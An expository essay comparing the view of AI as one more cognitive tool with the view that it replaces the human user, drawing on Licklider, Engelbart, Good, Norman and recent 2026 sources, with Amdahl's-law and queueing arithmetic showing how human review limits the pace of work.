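# Is AI one more cognitive tool, or does it replace the tool user?

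## The two views and the terms needed to compare them

A cognitive tool is an artifact that helps a person remember, calculate, reason or communicate. Examples include writing, maps, numerals, slide rules and computers. Each extended what people could think about but left some work to the tool user, the person who sets the aim, reads the tool's output and decides what to do next. Researchers disagree about whether artificial intelligence (AI) belongs in this series. The tool view is that AI is the latest and most powerful cognitive tool, and that its value still depends on a user. The replacement view is that AI can also take over the user's part, which would remove a limit that every earlier tool left in place.

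### One task, done three ways

Suppose a hydrologist wants to forecast the height of a river one day ahead from rainfall records. With a library, she finds papers on forecasting, picks a method, writes and runs a program herself, compares the forecasts with gauge readings, and works out what to change. With a chatbot, she describes the problem and has a suggested method and a program within a minute. The work then stops until she has read the answer, run the program, looked at the errors and typed her next request.

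She can go home if she uses an agent, an AI system that takes actions and uses the results to choose the next one. Before leaving, she tells it to lower the average error on five years of records that she has set aside for testing. The agent writes a program, runs it, checks the score, keeps or drops the change, and tries another. If each round takes five minutes, it can complete 120 rounds in a ten-hour night. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy did something similar with his setup for training GPT-2, an early language model. According to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research*, the agent found adjustments in one night that he had missed in months of tuning by hand.

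| Step | Library | Chatbot | Agent overnight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set an aim | Hydrologist | Hydrologist | Hydrologist, once, in the evening |
| Propose | Hydrologist | Chatbot | Agent |
| Carry out | Hydrologist | Hydrologist, with the chatbot's program | Agent |
| Check | Hydrologist | Hydrologist | A program that computes the error |
| Decide what comes next | Hydrologist | Hydrologist | Agent |

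The rows of the table make up the *work loop*, the repeated steps of an intellectual task. A *human step* is any step that waits for a person. The *bottleneck* is the step that limits the speed of the whole loop, however fast the other steps become. In the chatbot column, the bottleneck is almost certainly the hydrologist's step.

A *closed loop* is a work loop that runs for many rounds without a human step. The hydrologist's loop is closed only from evening to morning, since she chose the aim and will judge the result. It can run unattended because it has an *automatic checker*, a program that scores or verifies a result without a person. Software engineers use test suites this way, and mathematicians use proof checkers, which confirm each inference in a proof. If she had wanted a forecast that local farmers would find easy to understand, she would have had no such program, and the agent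 would have had to wait for her opinion or rely on its own.

*Augmentation* is the use of AI in which a person remains in the work loop and does more or better work. *Automation* is the use of AI in which the system does steps that a person used to do. The same system can do both. The chatbot automated the writing of the program and so augmented the hydrologist. Evidence that AI has automated some step therefore does little to show which view is right. The views disagree about whether a human step must remain somewhere in the loop, and how much the work suffers without one.

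*Oversight* is a person's ability to notice and understand what a system does, and to stop or correct it. A person can have it without taking part in every round. The hydrologist keeps it if she can follow the agent's log in the morning and undo a bad change, but not if the log is too long or too strange for her to understand.

### Why headroom is at stake

*Headroom* is how far artificial minds could exceed human thought before some other limit stops them. A brain has to fit inside a skull, its wiring takes up space that other parts need, and signals travel far more slowly along nerves than along wires. A mind on other hardware would not have these limits, which suggests a great deal of headroom. But people have long relied on more than their brains to think. Libraries hold what nobody could remember, computers do sums that nobody could finish, and institutions divide problems too large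 for one person among thousands. If culture and tools have already freed people from the brain's limits, there is less headroom than the hardware comparison suggests. There is more if a person must still read every tool's output and choose the next step, because the brain's limits then constrain the whole process.

### Licklider, Engelbart and Good

Both views were in print by the mid-1960s. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider described how he had tracked his own working hours in the spring and summer of 1957, because he could find no time-and-motion study of technical thinking. About 85 percent of his "thinking" time went into getting into a position to think. For example, he wanted to compare six experiments on how well listeners understand speech against background noise, but no two experimenters had measured the noise in the same way. He spent several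 hours calculating to put the data into comparable form, and then saw what he needed in a few seconds. He was also embarrassed to find that he had chosen problems largely by whether the clerical work was feasible. Licklider had observed only himself, and he feared that his case was typical, though he hoped it was not.

Licklider's remedy was a close partnership. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses, fix the criteria, judge the results, and handle rare cases that no program covered. Computers would turn hypotheses into models, run them against data, and plot the graphs. In terms of the work loop, the machine carries out the work and the person does nearly everything else. This was partly because people had to give a computer a course, meaning every step in order, whereas they could give a human assistant a goal and let the assistant work out the steps. Licklider expected computers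 to eventually devise their own procedures for stated goals, as the overnight agent does, but in 1960 that work had not got past demonstrations.

He also described a speed mismatch between people and computers. A large computer was too fast and too costly to stand idle while one person thought, so he proposed time-sharing, in which one machine serves many people in turn. Time-sharing saves machine time but doesn't speed up the person's work. He illustrated how slow that work could be with a commander who tries to direct a battle by computer. The commander formulates the problem today and spends tomorrow with a programmer. Next week the computer takes five minutes to assemble the program and 47 seconds to calculate an answer. By then the battle is over, and the computer has accounted for less than six minutes of the delay.

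Licklider distinguished the partnership from two other arrangements. In what an earlier writer had called "mechanically extended man", the person supplies all the initiative and the machine extends the arm or the eye. In large control systems already in service, operators did mainly what engineers had failed to automate, and Licklider observed that they were there more to give help than to receive it. He did not expect the partnership to last forever. He conceded, partly to avoid an argument with AI enthusiasts, that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not be able to do much militarily significant thinking by themselves until 1980. That left perhaps five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, though Licklider allowed that the 15 might be 10 or 500.

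In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), the engineer Douglas Engelbart described what a person with tools consists of. His unit of study was a human being together with language, artifacts, methodology (procedures and strategies) and the training to use them, which he abbreviated to H-LAM/T. A change in any of these can affect the others. To show how much depends on a simple artifact, Engelbart tied a pencil to a brick and wrote with it. His writing was slower and less precise, and larger when he hurried. He then asked how commerce, government and long written arguments would have developed in a civilization that had no better pencil.

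Engelbart's framework includes an early idea similar to the human step. Some processes run entirely inside the person, and some run inside an artifact without human intervention. Most of a working day consists of composites, which ultimately break down into purely human and purely artifact parts. Writing a memo, for example, takes planning, developing the subject matter, composing the text, producing a copy and distributing it. Engelbart added an "executive capability" that calls up these steps in the right order and at the right time. It corresponds to the last row of the table above, deciding what comes next, and he traced it to habit, strategy, intuition and prejudice, among other things. In his main illustration, an architect uses a computer called the "clerk" to design a house on a steep hillside. The clerk works out that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on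 midsummer mornings. The architect asks for every view, enters every wall and decides when the building looks right.

Engelbart called the result "intelligence amplification" and attributed the amplified intelligence to the whole system. He also thought that intelligence is probably not what limits a person's effectiveness today, and he expected better systems to bring gains as large as those in travel since the days of horseback and sailing boats. If he was right, poor tools and methods account for much of what people cannot do, and a better brain would help less than it seems. But his own framework also gives a reason for caution. People receive information only through limited senses and act only through limited motor channels. Every process that combines human and machine steps has to pass through these channels, and a faster computer does not widen them.

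The mathematician I. J. Good made the classic argument for replacement in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to explain how they could control it.

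The argument depends mostly on the word "every" in the definition. A machine that beats its designers at nine-tenths of design work but depends on them for the remaining tenth is not ultraintelligent in Good's sense, and each new generation of machines would have to wait for people to finish their tenth. Good was openly speculating about what would follow if someone built an ultraintelligent machine, and he left open whether anyone can. In a British television appearance in 1962, B. V. Bowden had objected that a machine only as clever as a person would not be worth building, because people can already produce human brains more easily in the usual way. Good replied that if engineers could reach ordinary human ability at all, doubling the money would fairly probably buy ultraintelligence.

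Until that day, he wrote, people and machines in very close partnership would perhaps perform the best intellectual feats, with the machine bringing speed and accuracy and the person imagination. He thought this division could change. In chess, many ideas that take imagination in an amateur are routine for a master, so a large part of imagination can be reduced to routine, and he thought much the same applied to other kinds of thought. He expected computers to send pulses about a million times as fast as the brain, but he noted that the brain does vastly more in parallel and guessed that an ultraintelligent machine would have to as well.

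### Who holds each view now

Klowden and Tao (2026), an art scholar and a mathematician, state the tool view plainly in *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI*. They call AI a natural evolution of the tools people have made for creating, organizing and spreading ideas. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) argue for building AI toward augmentation, which they describe as a minority position. For the replacement view, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Others expect the same outcome but give very different dates. In Patel's published conversation *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Daniel Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027, while Ege Erdil's median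 date for full automation was 2040.

The tool view has weakened in mathematics. In March 2026, Klowden and Tao acknowledged that earlier technologies mostly changed secondary matters such as how results spread, whereas AI automates large parts of the creative process and can largely automate even the writing of the prompt. They still considered deep conjectures out of reach for a fully autonomous AI. By November, Patel could cite a solution that AI found in 88 hours to a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. In *Math 2.0*, Tao (2026) says that people without special expertise increasingly obtain solutions to open problems, though he finds AI inadequate for tasks that are subjective, depend on the physical world or lack data.

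Tao now defends the human role by arguing that solving problems was only ever a proxy for more valuable goals. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) take a similar line in *Mathematics of the Future*. They report that language models can produce a decent result within an hour with little or no human intervention, and they want mathematicians to turn toward understanding, judgment and vision. This argument for keeping people involved is based on the purpose of mathematics, so it does not contradict the replacement view's claim that machines could do the work without them.

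One can also hold the tool view of present systems and the replacement view of later ones, as Licklider and Good did. In November 2025, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in the magazine Asterisk, brought together two groups of forecasters. One expected radical change within a decade, and the other expected gradual change like that from electricity. Both agreed that AI would function mostly as a tool until "strong AGI", meaning systems that learn, adapt and work on their own at least as well as top humans, and faster and more cheaply. They also agreed that strong AGI, if it came within the decade, would be nothing like a normal technology. One of their shared expectations, that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, now looks wrong. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, still combines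 the two positions. He calls it totally wrong to think that a system like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work, because today's models lack basic abilities to learn on the job, but he expects superintelligence by 2030.

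## What writing and other cognitive tools leave to their user

The tool view holds, in part, that AI leaves a person the same steps that earlier cognitive tools did. Writing, the abacus, the calculator and satellite navigation are useful test cases because they divide the work loop between person and tool in quite different ways.

### Four tools in the work loop

Writing takes over storage and delivery. A merchant who writes down his debts no longer has to remember them, and a partner in another town can use the same record years later. Writing also speeds up checking, because the merchant can reread an old entry line by line. But someone still has to read the record, judge whether it is right and decide what to do. The cognitive scientist Donald Norman, in *The Power of Representation*, points out that a book is a cognitive tool only for people who can read. Even then, it won't help them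 reflect unless they know how to reason about what they have read.

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates objects that written words seem intelligent but always give the same answer when questioned. Norman responds that the fault is the reader's. In the Middle Ages, people generally read aloud, often to an audience, and their teachers urged them to look for meanings beneath the literal one. By the end of the period, readers questioned and debated each idea, and because the author was absent, they had to supply both the objections and the replies.

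An abacus stores the intermediate results of a calculation, but its user still carries out every step herself, moving the beads by rules she has learned. A pocket calculator carries out all the steps of a calculation such as 1,237 × 456. She still has to choose the calculation, enter it correctly and know what the answer is for. If she multiplies where she should have divided, the multiplication will be correct but won't answer her question.

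Satellite navigation leaves the driver to set the destination and drive the car. The device proposes a route, checks the car's position, chooses each turn, and works out a new route if the driver misses one. The philosopher Marco Fasoli (2017), in *Substitutive, Complementary and Constitutive Cognitive Artifacts*, compares this with using a map. A traveler with a map has to match its symbols to the streets around her and pick the best way. With satellite navigation, she only needs to enter the destination correctly, tell left from right, and turn at the right moment.

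An ordinary consumer device therefore already chooses the next step, at least during a car journey. This is a problem for the simplest version of the tool view, in which tools never do so. Defenders of the tool view need the narrower claim that tools choose only within a task that a person has set and is still attending to.

### How a tool changes the task

In a 1991 paper, Norman distinguished two ways of looking at a person with a tool. In the system view, an outside observer sees the person and tool together perform better than the person could alone, so the tool looks like an amplifier. In the personal view, which is the user's own, the tool has changed the task without increasing any of the user's abilities. The philosopher John Danaher retells one of Norman's examples in a 2016 essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. Someone who remembers her errands unaided searches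 her memory. With a to-do list, she has to write the list, keep it somewhere and look at it when she needs it. The observer sees fewer forgotten errands, but she has three new tasks and can fail at any of them.

Norman's chapter describes a game in which two players take turns choosing digits from 1 to 9, without repeats, and the first to hold three digits that add up to 15 wins. The game is hard to play in one's head. But if the players arrange the digits in a square whose rows, columns and diagonals all add up to 15, it becomes tic-tac-toe, and they can see the right move at a glance. The two games have the same logic, and Norman notes that the arithmetic version is easier for a computer. Much of the work that goes into human tools is putting problems into a form that people can take in by eye, which a machine reading another machine's output doesn't need.

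The personal view also explains why some tools disappoint. Norman describes a study in which arthritis patients, with their medicine bottles in front of them, wrote down what they had to take each day. They made errors about 14 percent of the time on average, and those with seven or more doses a day made errors slightly over 30 percent of the time. With a pill box that has a compartment for each time of day, patients have less to remember, but they still have to interpret the prescription, which was already the hard part. One patient loaded a box with twice the recommended dose, and another design took more than nine minutes to fill. The psychologist Ruth Day had more success by rewriting a prescription as a table, with the drugs in rows and the times of day in columns. People interpreted it more accurately because they could read down the column for lunchtime.

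The chatbot changes the hydrologist's work in much the same way. An observer would see her produce forecasting programs much faster, but her job has changed from writing programs to reading and judging them, which takes a different skill and can go wrong in different ways.

Philosophers dispute whether a person and a tool can form a single mind. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Andy Clark and David Chalmers count some artifacts as real extensions of the mind, whereas Edwin Hutchins holds that using a shopping list requires different skills and leaves memory unchanged.

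### Teachers, serfs and substitutes

David Krakauer, the president of the Santa Fe Institute, sorts tools by what their users can do after the tools are gone. In an essay for the magazine Nautilus, he calls the abacus a complementary artifact, because expert users can put it away and work with a mental model of it. He also counts slide rules and maps as complementary, but calls calculators, satellite navigation and machine learning systems competitive artifacts, because people perform better only while they have them. Krakauer compares complementary artifacts to teachers and competitive ones to serfs. He is less afraid of an all-powerful machine than of apps that gradually take over small decisions, such as what to order from a menu.

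Danaher thinks this distinction is partly right but too simple, and he suspects that tools lie on a spectrum. He compares Krakauer's complementary artifacts to training wheels, which a child uses until she can balance without them. His own pen and notepad don't fit either category. He thinks much better with them and has never outgrown them, yet they don't do his thinking for him.

Danaher also doubts that competitive tools are generally bad for people. Writing displaced feats of memory, and people spent the effort they saved on other kinds of thinking, so the loss of one skill doesn't show that a tool has done harm. But Danaher doesn't think the history of writing settles the matter for AI. Expecting the same with AI means assuming that people will always find new and equally rewarding mental work. If machines are better than people in every cognitive domain, there may be no such work left.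 The history of writing doesn't test that assumption, because writing competed with people mainly at remembering.

Fasoli sorts tools by what the user's mind does while the tool is in use. Complementary artifacts, such as a map or a compass, support a mental process that the person still performs. Substitutive artifacts, such as a calculator or a satellite navigator, carry out all or most of the process. Constitutive artifacts make possible a task that could not exist without them, as a text does for reading. One object can belong to more than one category. A recipe is constitutive because the cook has to read it, and substitutive because it saves him from memorizing the dish.

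Whether a tool substitutes for a mental ability or complements it depends on the user as well as the tool. Fasoli imagines a traveler who has memorized a route and glances at the navigator once or twice to confirm it. She is using a substitutive tool as a complement. Fasoli considers this unusual, since people tend to avoid mental effort and let a tool do as much as it can. He adds that offloading can weaken an ability that needs constant practice when someone stops using it.

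A chatbot can serve in any of these roles. One student asks it to explain a method and then solves the next problem alone, while another copies out the answer. Agents are harder to classify. They are closest to Fasoli's substitutive tools, but those tools need a person to enter the data and act on the result, while the hydrologist's agent does both itself all night.

### The case that AI belongs in the series

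*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, published in *Science* in 2025, makes the strongest case for treating AI as one more tool. In it, the political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans argue that large models are a new way for people to use information that other people have accumulated, and that it is a mistake to see them as intelligent agents.

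The argument begins with humans' unusual ability to learn from one another. Writing, print, video and internet search each widened the range of people they could learn from. A language model widens it further, because engineers fit it to an enormous body of human text and tens of thousands of paid raters then help adjust its answers. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is dealing, through a machine, with thousands of earlier job applicants and those raters.

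Models also rearrange what they take in, which a library doesn't do. Farrell and colleagues compare models to markets and bureaucracies. A price compresses many facts about production into one number, and a buyer can act on it without understanding any of those facts. Election results and government statistics are similar summaries. All of them are "lossy", meaning they discard detail, and the missing detail can matter. Before the financial crisis of 2008, central banks relied on a few key variables and paid little attention to the instability building up in housing. Models are lossy too, and they tend to be most accurate in situations common in their training data and least accurate in rare or new ones.

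Cultural technologies spread what people produce by perceiving a changing world, acting on it, revising their ideas about it and inventing new goals. Without these human abilities, the technologies would have nothing to spread. Farrell and colleagues hold that large models lack these abilities and will not gain them from more data and computing power. They grant that an artificial system could have them in principle, since brains do, but in early 2025 they thought any such system was very far off.

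Shalizi (2025) is blunter in his solo paper, *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, which describes models as a form of information retrieval, with no beliefs, desires or plans. He argues that a model instructed to be an agent merely produces the kind of text that would follow a description of an agent. He finds fear of uncontrollable AI about as sensible as nightmares about card catalogs going feral.

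Print and bureaucracy are tools in this sense, and they helped to transform whole societies. Farrell and colleagues think that comparing AI to them raises its potential importance. Their account explains well where a model's knowledge comes from, but it explains less well what models can do with that knowledge. Gökce Sahin asks whether language models will add significantly to human knowledge or mostly repeat it. In mathematics they have added to it. The Millennium Prize solution that Patel cites was new, so nobody could have retrieved it from a catalog.

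The comparison with bureaucracies is also a problem for the tool view. A book has a reader, but a tax office has no single user who reads all its output and decides what it does next. It keeps running when any one clerk goes on vacation, and people remain part of it only because they fill its posts. Shalizi retells a story to show how alike organizations and information-processing systems are. In January 1956, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had written the Logic Theorist, an early AI program, but their computer was on back order. They gave cards with the program's rules and memory contents to Simon's wife, his three children and some graduate students. Each person acted as one component when called upon, and the group proved theorems. If people can fill in for parts of a program, programs may also be able to fill in for people in an organization, and the organization could keep running.

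### What the authors have said about agents since

Gopnik was still defending the cultural-technology view in an October 2025 interview, Conversations with Tyler's *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology*. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, also defend it and call it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. They accept that AI might completely automate some bureaucratic processes but deny that it can replace bureaucracy as a whole, mainly because officials have to balance goals that can't be measured on a common scale. The US Work Projects Administration, for example, had to choose between stimulating the economy and giving the unemployed immediate help. Optimization requires a single score, and no one had a formula for combining the two goals into one.

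This is a good reason to doubt that anyone could build an automatic checker for such decisions, but a weaker reason to think that only a person can make them, because the officials had no formula either. Farrell and Shalizi also argue that a human official can use an unusual case to rethink what the policy means, whereas an algorithm applies the categories it has already learned, sometimes with too much confidence. How much this limits AI depends on how well future systems recognize and learn from unfamiliar cases, which we can't determine from history.

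Evans has moved further from the 2025 article. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) still place AI in a sequence with language, writing, law and bureaucracy. They illustrate the sequence with a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what the accounts did for the economy, and they say the system was functionally more intelligent than he was. But unlike a clay tablet, an agent of the kind they describe can copy itself when it has a hard problem, give each copy a different subtask and combine the results. Evans and colleagues expect billions of people to live among hundreds of billions, and eventually trillions, of agents.

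They insist that humans remain in the loop, working alongside agents in shared institutions. They argue on political grounds that no concentration of intelligence, human or artificial, should regulate itself. A reader can accept this argument and still think AI replaces the tool user, because their description of how agents split up a problem doesn't require a person at each step.

### Four questions for a chatbot and an agent

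Much of this dispute depends on whether a model has goals or beliefs, which is hard to settle. It is easier to observe how the user and the tool divide the work. We can ask who interprets the output, who chooses the next step, whether the user can learn the skill, and whether the work continues when the user is away.

| Question | Book | Satellite navigator | Chatbot | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
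| Who interprets the output? | Reader | Driver, who has only to follow directions | User | Agent during the run, user at the end |
| Who chooses the next step? | Reader | Navigator, on the way to the driver's destination | User, with each new request | Agent, within the user's aim |
| Can the user absorb the skill? | Often | Seldom | Sometimes, with effort | Sometimes, from the result and the log |
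| Does work continue when the user is away? | No | No | Only to the end of the current answer | Yes |

A chatbot, like a book, leaves interpretation to its user. Heersmink (2021), in *Varieties of Artifacts*, observes that a neuroscientist sees more information in a brain scan than a novice does, and that such skills usually take training. A chatbot's answer is also more useful to someone who can judge it. Unlike a book, a chatbot gives a new reply when a reader questions it, but the reader still has to think of the question. An agent, by contrast, uses most of its output itself. When a program it has written fails, the agent receives the error message and writes a correction, and the user may never see either.

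The same feedback lets the agent choose its next step. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes the design of "language agents", which have a language model at their core. In one well-known example, the inhabitants of Smallville, a simulated town, decide how to behave by observing, reflecting and planning. The paper treats these agents as having beliefs and desires, and as the strongest case that existing AI systems have wellbeing. Shalizi would reject that description of the model at the core. Whoever is right, the system picks the next action in the work loop without waiting for a person.

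The chatbot and the agent differ less in how much the user learns. The hydrologist may pick up some programming from the chatbot, because she has to run its code and work out why the errors are so large. The agent gives her a finished program and a log. She could learn as much by studying them, but she no longer has to in order to finish the work. By Krakauer's standard, both systems are competitive artifacts for most users, though a few determined users can learn from them.

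The two differ most visibly on the last question. In Hyperdimensional's *Among the Agents*, Dean Ball lists things he has made with coding agents, including an autonomous options trader based on his own investment thesis and an agent that monitors an art market where he might buy something. Both can work while he does something else, whereas a chatbot answers and then waits.

However, computers have run long calculations unattended overnight for decades, and nobody took this as a sign that they had replaced their users. Those programs followed a course that a person had written out in advance, to use Licklider's word, and if something unexpected happened they stopped or carried on regardless. A satellite navigator chooses the next step, but only while someone is driving. An agent can interpret its results, choose what to do about them and keep going with nobody there. The tool view fits the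 chatbot well on all four questions, but it fits the agent only at the start and end of the job, when Ball supplies the investment thesis and the hydrologist decides in the morning whether the forecast is any good.

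## How a human step limits the speed of the whole task

A chatbot waits for its user after each answer, so she sets the pace of the work. The slowdown depends on how fast she reads and decides, and on how much of each round she spends reading.

### How fast people read and choose

In *How many words do we read per minute?*, Brysbaert (2019) pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English nonfiction at an average of 238 words a minute. The average for fiction is 260, because its words are shorter. Most adults read nonfiction at 175 to 300 words a minute, according to *Does reading speed matter?*, and the fastest reading that researchers have confirmed with comprehension intact is no more than 800. Those fastest readers were in a laboratory, where the words appeared one after another in the same spot, so their eyes didn't have to move.

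Brysbaert found no evidence that people can choose to read faster than they normally do, except by scanning a text instead of reading it. *A Lingering Question Addressed* reports that people's reading rate and their most efficient listening rate are very similar, so a chatbot that spoke its answers would save its user little time.

Language models produce text in tokens, which are fragments averaging about three-quarters of an English word. A model that produces 100 tokens a second, an ordinary speed for a commercial service, writes about 4,500 words a minute, 19 times the average reading speed of 238 words a minute. The British Psychological Society told readers that Brysbaert's manuscript, at more than 19,000 words, would take them about 80 minutes to read, while the model could write that many words in a little over four minutes. A user can also run ten copies of the model at once, but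 her reading speed stays the same.

Many other human activities are about as slow as reading. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister surveyed a wide range of behavior, including typing, movement, perception and memory, and found that people typically manage about 10 bits a second. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The rate measures how much uncertainty about a task's outcome a person removes each second.

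Typing shows how the estimate works. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. Most letters in English are easy to guess from the ones before them, so each character carries about one bit. The typist's rate is therefore about 10 bits a second. The same calculation for someone reading nonfiction gives about 20 bits a second.

Critics object that this measure leaves out most of what a nervous system does. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), a paper on brain-computer interfaces, explains that pressing a different key counts because it changes the text, but pressing the same key slightly harder or blinking between keystrokes doesn't. The typist's brain also keeps her upright and steers her fingers, which adds nothing to the 10 bits. The objection is good if the figure is supposed to describe how much a brain computes. It matters less for the work loop, because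 the next step can use only the choices a person makes.

The figure of 10 bits a second is also a weak guide to how long a human step takes. Approving or rejecting a proposal takes only one bit, but a person can't make ten such decisions a second because she first has to understand each proposal. Engelbart worried that people's senses and muscles are narrow channels, but widening them might not help much. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* suggests that people may not form their next choice fast enough to keep up with a wider channel.

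### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl argued that extra processors would speed up programs less than people hoped, because some parts of a program can't be divided among them. The formula now named after him applies to any task in which some steps get faster and others don't.

Let *T* be the time the task takes now. Let *p* be the fraction of that time spent on steps that a machine can speed up, and *s* the number of times faster it makes them. Those steps used to take *pT* and now take *pT/s*. The other steps still take (1 − *p*)*T*. The speedup of the whole task, *S*, is the old time divided by the new time, and *T* cancels out:

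S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

As *s* grows, *p/s* shrinks toward zero and *S* approaches 1/(1 − *p*). This limit quantifies the problem with Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine. If a machine takes over the work that fills nine-tenths of design time and people still do the rest, design can go at most ten times as fast, however good the machine is.

Suppose one round of the hydrologist's work consists of 60 minutes that a machine can take over and 10 minutes in which she reads the result, which is about 2,400 words at average speed. The share a machine can take over, *p*, is then 60/70, or about 0.86. A machine that works 100 times as fast cuts the 60 minutes to 36 seconds. The round then takes 10.6 minutes instead of 70, so it is 6.6 times as fast. Even if the machine took no time, she would still need 10 minutes to read the result, so no machine can make the round more than 7 times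 as fast.

Her reading took up 14 percent of the original round and takes up 94 percent of the new one, although she reads no more slowly than before. Doubling the machine's speed again would raise the overall speedup only from 6.6 to 6.8, whereas halving her reading time would raise it to 12.5. People have little reason to remove the human step when a slow tool takes up most of the time, but with a fast tool, that step takes up nearly all of it.

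If she leaves the loop and nothing replaces her check, the round takes 36 seconds and the speedup is about 117. If a machine also did her reading, at 100 times her speed, the round would take 42 seconds and the speedup would be exactly 100. Neither number measures whether the results would be as good.

Some steps are slow for reasons unrelated to people. Suppose each round also needs a five-minute experiment that can't be sped up, such as running water through a model channel. The original round then takes 75 minutes.

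| Round | Time before | Time with a machine 100 times as fast | Speedup | Limit with an instant machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person reads each result | 70 min | 10.6 min | 6.6 | 7 |
| No person | 70 min | 0.6 min | 117 | None |
| Person reads each result, plus experiment | 75 min | 15.6 min | 4.8 | 5 |
| No person, plus experiment | 75 min | 5.6 min | 13.4 | 15 |

The experiment has a modest effect on the speed of a round while the hydrologist is in the loop, but a very large one after she has left. Removing her from a round that already uses the fast machine makes it almost 18 times as fast if there is no experiment, but less than three times as fast if there is one. Replacing the person should therefore speed up work most when it consists entirely of computation, and much less when it involves waiting for cells to grow or concrete to set.

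### When proposals arrive faster than people can check them

So far the machine has waited for the person, but an agent can keep working, and unread work then piles up. Suppose a group of agents produces 12 proposals an hour and a reviewer needs ten minutes to check each one. She can check six an hour, so the queue grows by six an hour. After an eight-hour day, 48 proposals are waiting, and a new one will wait eight working hours for review. Faster agents would make the queue grow faster without increasing the number of proposals she checks.

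Queues form even when the reviewer has time to spare, because proposals tend to arrive in bunches and some take longer to check than others. In the simplest model from queueing theory, in which arrivals and checking times vary at random, the average number of proposals waiting or under review is ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the arrival rate divided by the rate at which she can check. The average is one if she is busy half the time, nine if she is busy 90 percent of the time, and 99 if she is busy 99 percent of the time, so she needs a good deal of slack to answer promptly.

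A real queue eventually stops growing because reviewers start to skim, people stop submitting, or someone limits what may enter. In October 2026, arXiv, the largest server for preprints (papers posted before peer review), chose to limit entry. Volunteer moderators look over each submission. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Monthly submissions took about eight years to double, then roughly doubled again in two. The September 2026 papers also generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators.

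Boboris explains that before AI, there was a practical limit to how fast anyone could produce independent papers, so moderators had to restrain only the few submitters who far exceeded it. With AI tools, that limit may no longer hold. arXiv now lets each submitter send up to two papers per calendar month and have up to three active at a time. Boboris calls the rule a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

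Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a fairly small proportion of authors were submitting many low-quality papers and taking up a disproportionate share of the moderators' time. As a result, good papers could wait for days or weeks. arXiv had already stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science, begun requiring new authors to be endorsed by an existing author, and threatened a one-year ban for anyone who submitted AI slop. These measures all reduce the amount of material to check, but they don't make checking faster.

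The cap did not reduce total submissions in its first month. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 submissions in October. October is a day longer than September, so the daily rate rose by only about 1 percent, and one month is too little to tell whether the cap slowed the growth. The astrophysics blogger telescoper (2026) points out that the cap applies to whoever submits a paper and not to all its authors, so members of a large collaboration can get around the cap by taking turns submitting.

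The biologist Avasthi (2026) objects to the reasoning behind the cap. A researcher with AI tools and an automated laboratory can now answer one question and move on to another in days instead of months. Because arXiv bases the cap on how much time its volunteers have, "human bandwidth" determines how much science enters the record. Rejected papers also count toward an author's limit of two. Avasthi describes the bottleneck accurately, but if arXiv lifted the cap, the same volunteers would still have to get through the papers, which would wait in a queue instead.

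### Evidence that the bottleneck moves to checking

If AI speeds up the early steps of research, later steps should then hold up the work. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in *AI in Science*, a study by Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech that included a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average, the scientists reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

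In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall also reports that about 44 percent of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research in the past two years. Of those who saved time with AI, 89 percent spent more than a tenth of the saved time checking its output, and 46 percent spent more than a quarter. For someone who saves seven hours, a quarter is an hour and 45 minutes.

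These are self-reports, and the researchers recruited the scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI. It's also unclear whether a longer list of hypotheses is a problem. Scientists had more ideas than they could test long before AI, and a surplus is better than a shortage if the ideas are good. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), Codreanu says the study didn't look at the quality of the hypotheses, though he suspects that many are worth considering. A laboratory that can run only a few experiments has to choose among the hypotheses, which adds another human step.

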